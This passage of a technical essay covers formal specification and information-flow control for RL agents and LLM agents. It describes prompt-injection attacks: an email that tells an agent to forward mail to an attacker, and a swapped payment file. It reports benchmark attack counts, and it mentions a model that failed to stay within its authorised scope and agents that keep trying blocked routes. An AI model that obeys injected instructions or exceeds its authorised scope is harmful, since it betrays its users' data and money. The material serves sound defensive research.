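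An assistant that tosses its own fair coin to choose between the two leaking policies is safe, because its output is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the secret is. The one-time pad in cryptography works the same way. An expected score can't reflect that the mixture is safe, because it always gives the mixture the average of the two leaking policies' scores.

A reward function can still help state the requirement if nobody tries to maximise it. Let the score be 1 if the assistant outputs 1 when the secret is 1, −1 if it outputs 1 when the secret is 0, and 0 otherwise. If the two secrets are equally likely, the expected score is half the difference between the probabilities of outputting 1 under each secret. Both safe policies score 0, as does the coin-tossing one, while the leaking policies score ½ and −½. "The expected score is exactly 0" therefore expresses noninterference in this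 case. But the designer has to know how likely each secret is. If the secret is 1 with probability 0.6, "always 1" scores 0.2 although it is still safe. With more secrets and outputs, the designer also needs several such equations to hold at once.

Reward functions can express some hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues wrote only that they "cannot typically" do so. One example, from Clarkson and Schneider, is a service whose mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. This is a hyperproperty because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. A designer can give each response a reward of 1 minus its time in seconds and require an expected total of at least 0. Two responses that take 0.5 and 1.2 seconds earn 0.5 and −0.2, so their total is positive and their mean time is below one second. Under this reward, every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable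 one. The delivery company's limit on crashes is a hyperproperty of the same kind.

### Similar inputs, similar outputs

Some requirements on neural networks also compare runs, where a run is one input and its output. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Sanjit Seshia and others, lists many such requirements, although *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the survey states most of them without formulas. Seshia's 2021 slides, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, draw on the survey and classify several of the requirements as trace properties or hyperproperties.

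A network f is locally robust around an input x if every input x′ within distance δ of x gives an output within ε of f(x). Seshia treats this as a trace property. Since x and f(x) are fixed in advance, we can check each x′ separately. Global robustness requires the same of every pair of inputs within δ of each other, so it is a hyperproperty whose violations each consist of two runs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) argues that checking robustness around individual inputs can't establish the robustness of the whole network.

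Individual fairness has the same form. A network that rates loan applications should treat two similar applicants similarly, so it may approve both or reject both, but not approve only one. The four-policy sum applies again, because under any reward that scores the two decisions separately, the rewards for "approve both" and "reject both" add up to the same total as the rewards for the two unfair policies.

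Taken literally, the global requirements are too strict for a network that has to choose between classes. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns at least $30,000. Two applicants who earn $29,999 and $30,001 are similar but get different answers. Any threshold creates such a pair, so only a network that treats everyone alike can pass. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) presents a definition of robustness that gives the network an extra output for marking inputs where it isn't robust. The 2024 paper instead verifies requirements that take the network's confidence into account. For fairness, the problem disappears if "similar" means identical except for a protected characteristic such as sex, because then no chain of small differences connects rich applicants to poor ones.

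The choice of distance also matters for images. Moving a car slightly changes many pixels but hardly changes the scene, while an attacker's small change to each pixel may never occur on a real road. Seshia therefore describes semantic robustness, which compares scene descriptions. If two descriptions are similar and a renderer turns them into images x and x′, then f(x) and f(x′) must be similar. The designer has to supply the renderer and decide which features of a scene matter.

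### Agents that read untrusted text

Noninterference can guard against untrusted inputs as well as protect secret ones. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward her top email to an attacker. This is a prompt injection, an attack that tries to make an agent follow instructions in text it should only read. Filters that look for suspicious text catch some injections, but they aren't guaranteed to catch all of them.

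Information-flow control tracks where data came from and ignores its content. Each piece of data has a label that marks it, for example, as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Anything derived from several pieces gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

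*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's idea of using two language models. A privileged model plans the work without reading untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads that data and returns values but can't call tools such as email. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records the origin of each value, and checks a policy before every tool call. The malicious email can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. It could still corrupt a value the plan takes from an email, such as a recipient's address, and the policy checks are meant to stop such values from reaching sensitive tools.

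Costa and colleagues built FIDES, whose planner chooses its next action as results come in. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation takes on the restrictive label. Before each tool call, FIDES applies fixed rules. One blocks consequential actions influenced by untrusted data. Another allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything that went into it. The second rule alone wouldn't prevent an injection but would limit the damage.

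Some tasks can't be planned without information from untrusted data. For example, a planner asked to create a calendar entry if an email requests a meeting has to know whether the email does. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no" and record in the label that the answer carries only one bit. A policy can then accept this small influence, because an attacker could change the answer but not use it to pass an instruction to the planner.

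FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It stops secret data from flowing directly into public channels, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls and in what order may still infer something about the secret. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because the agent essentially couldn't use any tool with a publicly visible effect after reading anything secret. Their formal model also assumes that the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

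CaMeL has no comparable theorem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions and dynamic types make it hard to analyse a plan before running it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in the tracking that could let secrets leak.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything, both running GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of successful attacks in separate tests, after the researchers removed cases they thought the benchmark misjudged.

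| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Someone deciding whether to add the protection would compare the first row with the last. With GPT-4o, the average share of tasks completed over the four settings falls from 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest, and emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent under the same checks, or 16 more with OpenAI's stronger model o1. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other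 failures came from the model confusing variable names or calling unnecessary tools, so better models should reduce them.

The zeros in the last column are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying such an agent doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it has to decide for itself which fields an attacker could write to.

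Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With its policies off, it completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with both, and every attack in the completed runs failed. The suite has only 16 tasks, so these percentages are uncertain by about 25 points either way, but other work found a similar drop. TypeGuard, a 2026 system by Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, checks an agent's programs with Haskell's type system. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 of the same tasks with its policies on.

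### Proofs about the whole agent

Garby and colleagues' calculus is a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the language model. The labels stay attached when the model writes code and the agent runs it. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language. Their proof, which a computer has checked, covers the actual interpreter that calls the language model.

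Language models choose their answers at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. If two runs start with inputs that differ only in their secrets, and the program always finishes, each public result must have the same probability in both runs. An assistant that makes random choices can therefore meet this requirement. If the program may fail to finish, the theorem allows a small difference. For example, if the program fails to finish 2% of the time under each secret, the probability of any public result can differ by at most two percentage points. An attacker who can run the program many times might still learn more by observing when it fails.

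The language also has an "endorse" instruction, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. In one example, an assistant sorts an email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sender can influence which category the assistant picks but can't write the subject line. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data, but a reviewer can find every exception by looking for the instruction. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't cause a secret to leak, no matter how the program uses it.

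Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in this language on the same banking tasks. The agent drafts its program against a simulated bank, so failed attempts can't expose the planner to real untrusted data. With one model and tracking always on, it completed 75% of tasks, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies. However, the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse data in its own programs, so the two systems aren't equally strict. Without endorsement, the two models tested that way completed 62.5% and 54% of tasks.

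Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. But 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack need a tool call that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data usually defeats them without label checks. The other 47 test the tracking better, and both successful attacks came from a single one of these combinations. Odersky and colleagues report a similar result for tacit, which uses the type system of the language Scala. It resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks, although it lets the model read untrusted data while planning.

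### Permitted disclosures and harmful text

Most useful systems have to reveal something about their secrets. A password checker violates observational determinism because its public reply depends on whether the guess matches the secret password. Clarkson and colleagues handle this by comparing only trajectories in which the check has the same result, so the checker may reveal that result but nothing else. HyperLTL can also limit how much a system reveals. If no three runs of a deterministic program have the same public inputs but three different public outputs, the program reveals at most one bit about a uniformly random secret. However, that bit could be whether a patient has a serious disease, and a limit on the number of bits doesn't account for how sensitive they are.

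For agents, the people who write the labels and tool policies decide what to permit. *SPA* (2026), which studies agents that persist across queries, notes that detailed rules for each tool can express more than a single ordering of labels, but the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete. If someone labels a public web page as trusted, a proof about the interpreter won't reveal the mistake. The proof of noninterference also doesn't prevent errors without an attacker, such as paying the wrong bill because the model misunderstood the user.

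Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent used the same scenario. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. By making that payment, the agent does what the user asked. Tracking alone can stop the attack only by preventing the agent from using the file, which would also block the honest version of the task. To distinguish the two, the agent would have to judge whether the request was suspicious. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case with CaMeL and excluded it from the attacks they meant to stop.

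Untrusted text can also do harm without changing any action. In the project example, an email could cause the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary. The agent would still send it to the right manager, and no secret would leak. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data, but then the agent couldn't summarise emails from strangers.

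## Agents whose runs must fit together: learning from hyperproperties

Noninterference compares runs of one assistant that never happen together. When several agents share a task, a requirement may instead compare the agents' runs with each other. Suppose a firefighting robot and a medical robot work on a grid with cells a, b and c in the bottom row, d, e and f in the middle and g, h and i at the top. Both start at a. Cells c, f and i are on fire, and there are victims at f and g. The firefighter puts out a fire by entering its cell, and the medic rescues a victim the same way. The robots must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has.

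Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, write these requirements as a HyperLTL formula, where τ₁ is a run of the firefighter and τ₂ a run of the medic:

∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ (fires ∧ victims ∧ range ∧ order)

- fires: F c(τ₁) ∧ F f(τ₁) ∧ F i(τ₁)
- victims: F f(τ₂) ∧ F g(τ₂)
- range: G (distance(τ₁, τ₂) < 3)
- order: (¬c(τ₂) U c(τ₁)) ∧ (¬f(τ₂) U f(τ₁)) ∧ (¬i(τ₂) U i(τ₁))

In words, for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic such that all four parts hold.

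The firefighter's quickest route, through b, c and f to i, takes four moves, but the medic then can't reach g before the fourth step, because g is more than two cells from b, c and f. The medic therefore needs at least six steps to rescue both victims. If the firefighter instead goes through d, g, h, i and f to c, it needs six moves, but the medic can finish in five. Hsu and colleagues expect that with an ordinary reward of 50 for each fire, 10 for each victim and −100 for each breach, the firefighter would learn the quickest route and the medic would move back and forth between a and d.

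### From "there is a run" to a policy

The formula switches from "for every" to "there is", which logicians call a quantifier alternation. With "for every" in both places, each run of the firefighter would have to fit each run of the medic. That is too strict because a medic's run that suits one of the firefighter's routes may break the range limit on another.

Hsu and colleagues remove the alternation by Skolemisation, a method named after the logician Thoralf Skolem. It replaces "for every x there is a y" with a function that gives a y for each x. For example, "every number has a larger one" becomes "n + 1 is larger than n, for every n". The wildfire formula becomes

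∃f ∀τ₁ ψ(τ₁, f(τ₁))

where ψ stands for the four parts and f gives the medic's run for each run of the firefighter. A neural network then learns f as a policy, which chooses the medic's next move from what the firefighter has done so far.

A policy is weaker than a Skolem function because the function can use the firefighter's whole run, including moves the firefighter hasn't made yet. If the medic had to enter at step 1 the cell that the firefighter would enter at step 5, the formula could be true even though no policy could guarantee it.

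Training also greatly weakens "for every run". The algorithm adjusts both robots' policies together to maximise their joint score, so the medic practises only with a cooperative firefighter. The firefighter's runs do need some restriction, because if τ₁ ranged over every possible run, it would include runs in which the firefighter never moves and puts out no fires, and the formula would be false. But if moves never fail and both learned policies are deterministic, each robot has only one run, and "every" and "some" mean the same thing. A medic trained this way may do badly beside a human firefighter who takes another route.

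### Scoring a near miss

If a learner is told only whether a run satisfied the formula, it has little to go on until it first succeeds. Hsu and colleagues therefore give each run a robustness score, which measures how nearly the run satisfies the formula:

- "x < c" scores c − x, so robots two cells apart score 1 for range and robots four cells apart score −1;
- "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lowest score of its parts, and "or" takes the highest;
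- "always" takes the lowest score over the steps, and "eventually" takes the highest;
- for "φ until ψ", each step gets the lowest of ψ's score there and φ's scores before it, and the formula gets the score of the best step.

A program pairs the two runs step by step and scores the combined run after every move. A standard algorithm, such as deep Q-networks (DQN) or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses these scores as rewards.

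Because the robots move at the same time in the same grid, the run of pairs is one run of the whole system, and each part of the formula is an ordinary temporal formula about it. This makes the problem easier than that of the assistant's secret, where the two runs to compare never happen together. A trainer could bring them together by running two copies of the assistant, one with the secret 0 and one with the secret 1, and rewarding equal outputs. "Always 0" and "always 1" would then score 1 and both leaking policies would score 0, which no reward for single runs can achieve. But the assistant that tosses its own coin to choose between the leaking policies would score only ½, although it is safe.

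Hsu and colleagues claim to prove that policies with the best expected score also have the best chance of satisfying the formula, but this isn't true in general. Suppose an agent starts 20 cells from its goal, and its score for "eventually goal" is 1 minus its shortest distance from the goal so far. One vehicle takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise never leaves, for an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1. A second vehicle always stops one cell short of the goal, for a score of 0. The agent learns to take the second vehicle and never satisfies the formula.

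The score also depends on a hand-written translation of the basic conditions into numbers. "The robots never share a cell" becomes the distance between the robots minus 1. Robots in neighbouring cells therefore score 0, the same as a borderline failure, even though the formula allows those positions.

### What the agents learned

In the wildfire tests, PPO trained for 5,000 episodes with either robustness scores or a hand-written reward.

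| Grid | Reward | Average distance apart | Steps to put out the fires | Steps to rescue the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | Hand-written | 2.5 | 33 | 787 |
| 3 × 3 | Robustness | 2.3 | 19 | 144 |
| 5 × 5 | Hand-written | 4.2 | 63 | Over 10,000 |
| 5 × 5 | Robustness | 2.1 | 60 | 8,058 |

The robustness scores did better throughout, but 144 steps is a poor result for a task that takes six, possibly because the state, as the paper describes it, contains only positions, so the network can't tell which fires are already out. On the larger grid, a second hand-written reward was faster than the robustness scores at both jobs, with 31 and 7,058 steps, but did worse on distance.

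These averages also don't show how often the robots satisfied the formula. The robots could break the range limit many times and still average a distance of 2.1. For the small grid, a model checker could easily compute the exact probability that the finished policies satisfy the formula. There are only 2,592 states (81 pairs of positions, times 8 combinations of fires, times 4 of victims), plus a marker for whether the robots have broken a rule.

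In another test, two robots had to reach separate goals without colliding. The baselines were CQ-learning with and without a shield that blocks unsafe moves. CQ-learning is a multi-agent method that takes the other robot into account only where the two interfere.

| Map | CQ-learning: steps, collisions | With a shield | With robustness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0, 0.19 | 17.4, 0 | 7.6, 0.25 |
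| Pentagon | 36.5, 0.28 | 75.2, 0 | 11.9, 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0, 0.01 | 11.5, 0 | 12.5, 0 |
| MIT | 41.3, 0.20 | 33.5, 0 | 23.2, 0 |

The robustness scores gave the fastest routes on three maps. On two of those, the robots collided slightly more often than with plain CQ-learning, but the differences are within the margin of error. Only the shield prevented every collision, as the formula requires, though Hsu and colleagues call the collision rates with robustness scores low.

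Deep Sea Treasure is normally a game in which one submarine trades treasure against time. Hsu and colleagues split it between a collector and a driver, who must always be in the same cell. The formula requires that for every run in which the collector picks up the treasures, the driver has a run that stays within a time limit. After 500 episodes of PPO, the agents trained on robustness scores needed 72 steps to collect more than 30 units of treasure, and those with a hand-written reward needed 268. After 1,000 episodes, the agents trained on robustness scores needed 184 steps and the others needed 40. With DQN, the agents trained on robustness scores also became slower with more training, but they stayed well ahead of the baseline.

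The Post correspondence problem is a puzzle with dominoes that have a word on each half. The player may use each domino any number of times and must find a sequence whose top words, read together, match the bottom ones. With five or six dominoes, DQN found more matches with robustness scores than with hand-written rewards, and with three of the four hand-written rewards it found none for six dominoes. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists. These successes don't contradict this, because trying all sequences in order of length will find a solution if one exists.

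The method also worked for a fairness requirement in which both quantifiers are "for every". Two agents shared a resource, and their totals had to stay within 10 units of each other. By the end of training, each agent received 40 to 45 units per episode, out of a possible 50 under an even split. With one hand-written reward, the agents used the whole resource but divided it unevenly.

### Comparing probabilities

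For the assistant that tosses a coin, a formula has to compare the probabilities of an output under different secrets. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, extended PCTL with quantifiers over the states of a Markov chain. Let "one" mean that the assistant outputs 1, and let the initial states differ only in the secret:

∀s ∀s′ ((init(s) ∧ init(s′)) → P(F one(s)) = P(F one(s′)))

The coin-tossing assistant satisfies this, and the leaking policies don't.

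*Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends HyperPCTL from Markov chains, where the policy is already fixed, to MDPs by adding quantifiers over policies. In one of its examples, two programs share a processor. One counts a secret number down to zero and then sets a public variable to 1, while the other sets the variable to 2. If a fair coin decides which program takes each turn, the variable ends at 2 with probability ½ when the secret is 0, but only ¼ when the secret is 1, so someone who watches many runs can estimate the secret. With the quantifier "for every policy", a specification can require these probabilities to be the same for every secret, under every way of sharing the processor, including one that an attacker chooses.

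In the same year, Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduced PHL, or probabilistic hyper logic, which quantifies over both policies and runs. In their example, two warehouse robots may be heading for the same place, and robot 1's chances should hardly depend on what robot 2 does:

∀σ₁ ∀σ₂ ((∀π₁:σ₁ ∀π₂:σ₂ G(move(π₁) ↔ move(π₂))) → P(F goal(σ₁)) − P(F goal(σ₂)) ≤ ε)

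Each σ is a joint plan for both robots, and each π is a run of that plan. "Move" means that robot 1 moves towards the goal, and "goal" means that robot 1 is at the goal and robot 2 is not. The formula requires that if robot 1 makes the same moves under two joint plans, its chances of success differ by at most ε. Unlike the training in the wildfire example, this requirement covers every plan the other robot might follow. However, the "if" condition compares all pairs of runs, so it holds only if robot 1 moves at the same times in every run. The formula therefore puts no limit on plans in which robot 1 reacts to chance events.

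### What a program can check

For MDPs, model checking is undecidable in both logics. The proofs start from machines that read an infinite sequence of letters and change state at random. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always tell whether some sequence gives such a machine a positive probability of visiting an accepting state infinitely often. In the proofs, a policy chooses the letters, and all its runs must contain the same sequence. The policy therefore can't react to the machine's state and amounts to one fixed sequence, so deciding whether a suitable policy exists is the same undecidable problem.

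The proof depends on searching through policies with unlimited memory. A program can check fixed policies with finite memory. It can also check all deterministic policies with a given amount of memory, because there are finitely many of them. Ábrahám and colleagues allow only policies without memory. For a formula with one policy quantifier, the problem is then NP-complete in the number of states if the quantifier is "there is" and coNP-complete if it is "for every".

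This restriction can change the answer. Suppose an agent can wait in a room or leave it for good, and the requirement is to leave with probability exactly ½. If a policy without memory has any positive probability of leaving at each step, it will eventually leave with probability 1. To meet the requirement, the agent must toss a coin once and remember the result.

Even with the restriction, Ábrahám and colleagues' prototype could handle only models far smaller than the ACAS X model, which had 4.8 million states. It took under a second on a model with 7 states and 85 minutes on a password checker with 140. Searching a model with 20 states and 404 transitions for a way to simulate a six-sided die with coin tosses took over 16 hours.

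Dimitrova and colleagues instead keep policies with unlimited memory and accept that some questions will go unanswered. To prove a formula about two policies, their method replaces them with one combined policy that sees both copies of the system. A combined policy can do everything two separate ones can, and more, so if it can't exceed the limit, they can't either. If it can exceed the limit, the result is inconclusive. A second program then looks for a counterexample among deterministic policies with limited memory.

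A narrower language can avoid the problem. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that only compare probabilities of events such as reaching a state, possibly from different starting points or under different policies. A program can often check these requirements in polynomial time, even for policies with unlimited memory and randomness. On benchmarks that fit this language, the paper's tool was orders of magnitude faster than tools for the general logics.

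One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin. The method tosses the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. In this example, the probability of heads can change from toss to toss but always lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and each policy represents one way it can change. The program gives a reward of 1 for ending with heads then tails and −1 for tails then heads, so the expected reward is the difference between the two probabilities. It then computes the lowest and highest expected reward over all policies. This confirms that the two probabilities never differ by more than 0.1, though they are not always equal. The largest possible difference is about 0.04, which occurs when the first toss of each pair has the higher probability of heads and the second the lower.

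This works because the program can evaluate each probability separately on the original model. Checking that two independent runs agree at every step requires a model that tracks both runs together, so the language of Gerlach and colleagues cannot express that requirement.

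## A software agent that must stay within its authorised scope

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

For an agent that works on someone's computer, the authorised scope is often stated in a sentence such as "change only files in this project and ask before sending anything outside". Somebody has to decide what counts as "outside" and what counts as consent before there is a formula to check. This is harder than in the earlier cases, where the relevant events, such as a robot being in the fire, were easy to name.

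### Turning the instruction into a formula

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to write a file, run a command or send an email. Ordinary software carries out these requests, so it can inspect each one before anything happens. Suppose each step of a trajectory is one of three events: the agent changes a file, the agent sends a message outside, or the user approves a request. A first draft of the rule is

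G(change → in project) ∧ (¬send U approve)

The first half requires every changed file to be in the project folder. The second half forbids sending until the user has approved.

This draft gets two simple cases wrong. In the first, the agent corrects a spelling mistake in a project file and stops. It sends nothing, so it has no reason to ask for approval, but "until" requires approval to come at some point, so this harmless run violates the rule. In the second, the agent asks whether it may send a build log to a colleague, the user agrees, and the agent sends the customer list to a supplier. This run satisfies the rule because one approval permits every later message.

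To fix both, the designer can allow for messages that never go out and tie each approval to one message m, meaning a particular text with its attachments and recipient. Let

A(m) = (¬send(m) U approve(m)) ∨ G ¬send(m)

which means that m doesn't go out before the user approves it. The new rule for sending is

A(m) ∧ G(send(m) → X A(m)), for every message m.

The second part restarts the condition each time the agent sends a message, so the agent needs a new approval to send the same message again. A program can check this rule by keeping a list of messages that the user has approved but the agent hasn't yet sent.

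"Outside" still needs a definition. A list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can list every forbidden address in advance. But an agent that searches the web for an error message also sends that message to the search company, and an agent that uploads its work to a shared server sends it to everyone with access. The designer has to decide whether these count as sending data outside. Approval should come through a channel that only the user can write to, since otherwise a line in a file saying that the user agrees might count as consent. The request for approval should also show the recipient and the content, because a user who is asked only "May I send the results?" can't tell what she is approving.

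As with reaching a goal, an undiscounted reward function with memory can express this rule, by giving −1 at the first violation. Adding a reward for the task creates the same problem the delivery company had, because a valuable enough task would outweigh the penalty for sending an unapproved message. A check outside the agent avoids this because it blocks the message regardless of how much the agent would gain.

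### Checking before the run or during it

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what such agents may do. Fifteen of the studies check a plan before the agent starts, eight check while it runs, and six check afterwards. A check in advance can cover every path through a workflow. When AgentProof, a program that does this, checked 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy requiring human approval. But this kind of check works only if developers have laid out the workflow beforehand. Most agents choose each call only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check.

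The review is a rough survey of the field. One person did the original screening, and when the researchers repeated the search, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten relevant studies that the review had missed.

### Rules that stop a call or ask the user

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules that run alongside an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a bank transfer might trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, requests confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the language model reconsider. The rule "Ask before sending anything outside" fits this form well, and because AgentSpec requests the confirmation itself, the rule doesn't depend on the agent to do so.

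The researchers first tested an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's claim of over 90% fits the data if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. The researchers analysed each program carefully, which a user who gets such requests all day might not do.

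In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquid only onto objects listed as allowed to get wet, covered 96 of the dangerous cases. The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the rules would prevent hazards nobody has described.

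### Rules about the history of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls and about facts in the tools' databases. In one example, a shop's assistant may look up an order only if it has already successfully looked up a customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

Agent-C turns the rule and the history of calls into a logical formula. Before each call, a solver checks whether adding the call would break the rule. If it would, the language model has to generate a different call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back and change a single argument while the model is still writing the call. Providers of closed models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C rejects whole calls and asks for new ones.

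The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Without Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules 83.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.4%. With it, both reached 100%, which is expected if the program works, because it blocks every call that breaks a formula. Task success also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude. Part of this gain is because Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent followed the policy, so an unrestricted agent gets no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule.

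The gain was larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, which succeeded in 26% of the shop tasks without rules, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C.

### Predicting a violation from logs

A rule that fires just before a forbidden call may fire too late, for example when a car can no longer brake in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), earlier known as Pro2Guard, instead estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later in the run.

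For the agent with a project folder, each state could record whether the agent has read a confidential file, whether it has started a message to an outsider, and whether the user has approved. A program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in past runs and builds a Markov chain from the frequencies. It adds 1 to the count of every transition the designer considers possible, so that a rare event doesn't get a probability of 0 just because it isn't in the logs. If the logs contain 200 visits to a state with four possible next states, and 20 of these visits led straight to a violation, the estimated probability of that transition is 21/204, or about 10.3%. A possible transition from the same state that never occurred gets 1/204, or about 0.5%.

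While the agent runs, a model checker evaluates the PCTL query P=?(G not unsafe), which gives the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. If this probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt or halts the agent. In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent's task completion rate was 80.4% of its unmonitored rate. (Dantas and colleagues' review mistakenly gives 80.4% as the completion rate.) Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion more.

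ProbGuard can also monitor systems without a language model, and Wang and Wei tested it on the driving software Apollo. With a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. With a threshold of 0.7, it was up to 38.66 seconds in one scenario but only 0.77 in another. Wang and Wei built each Markov chain from 30 recorded runs, far fewer than the method's formal guarantee requires. They say they were testing how useful the method is with realistic amounts of data.

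The frequencies describe the agent that produced the logs. If the developer replaces the language model, the new agent may behave differently in the same states, so the estimates may be wrong until the developer updates them from new logs.

### What blocking costs

| System and test | Rule-breaking or unsafe behaviour | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household | From up to 79% of dangerous tasks to 0% | From 58.6% to 54.3% of safe tasks |
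| ProbGuard with warnings, household | Down by 65% | 80.4% of the unmonitored level |
| Agent-C with GPT-5, customer service | From 16.3% to 0% | From 66.1% to 70.6% |
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | From 22.6% to 0% | From 71.8% to 75.2% |

The rows use different measures, so they don't show which system is best. A further study, discussed by Dantas and colleagues, also used τ-bench, with two small open-weight models, and found a much larger drop in task success. Up to 94% of unsafe calls were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, a result known as the "verifier tax". After a block, the agents kept trying other forbidden routes, and their tasks stalled.

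Dantas and colleagues suggest that a refused call puts the agent in a situation that was rare in its training, where it makes more mistakes, and each mistake leads to more unfamiliar situations. In a standard analysis of imitation learning, an agent with an error rate of ε per step can then make mistakes in proportion to T²ε over T steps, instead of Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, T²ε is 4 and Tε is 0.2. Nobody has tested this explanation on these agents.

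Agent-C may avoid the problem because it makes the model produce a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. But the two studies used different models, and small models may fail many of these tasks even when nothing blocks them. Dantas and colleagues give the verifier tax their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of their nine main claims.

### How often translations are wrong

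All these systems need somebody to write the rules. A language model can translate them from ordinary language, and the result is usually grammatical but may not match what the user meant. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of its translations were valid PDDL, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%.

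These figures are only indirect evidence about safety rules. A planning problem includes all the objects, starting facts and goals, so it offers more opportunities for error than one short rule. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o. For temporal logic, the review found that over 90% of translations were grammatical, but no study reported a rate of wrong meanings below 10% in open-ended domains. Kamath and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that the strongest models can translate ordinary language into Agent-C's rules.

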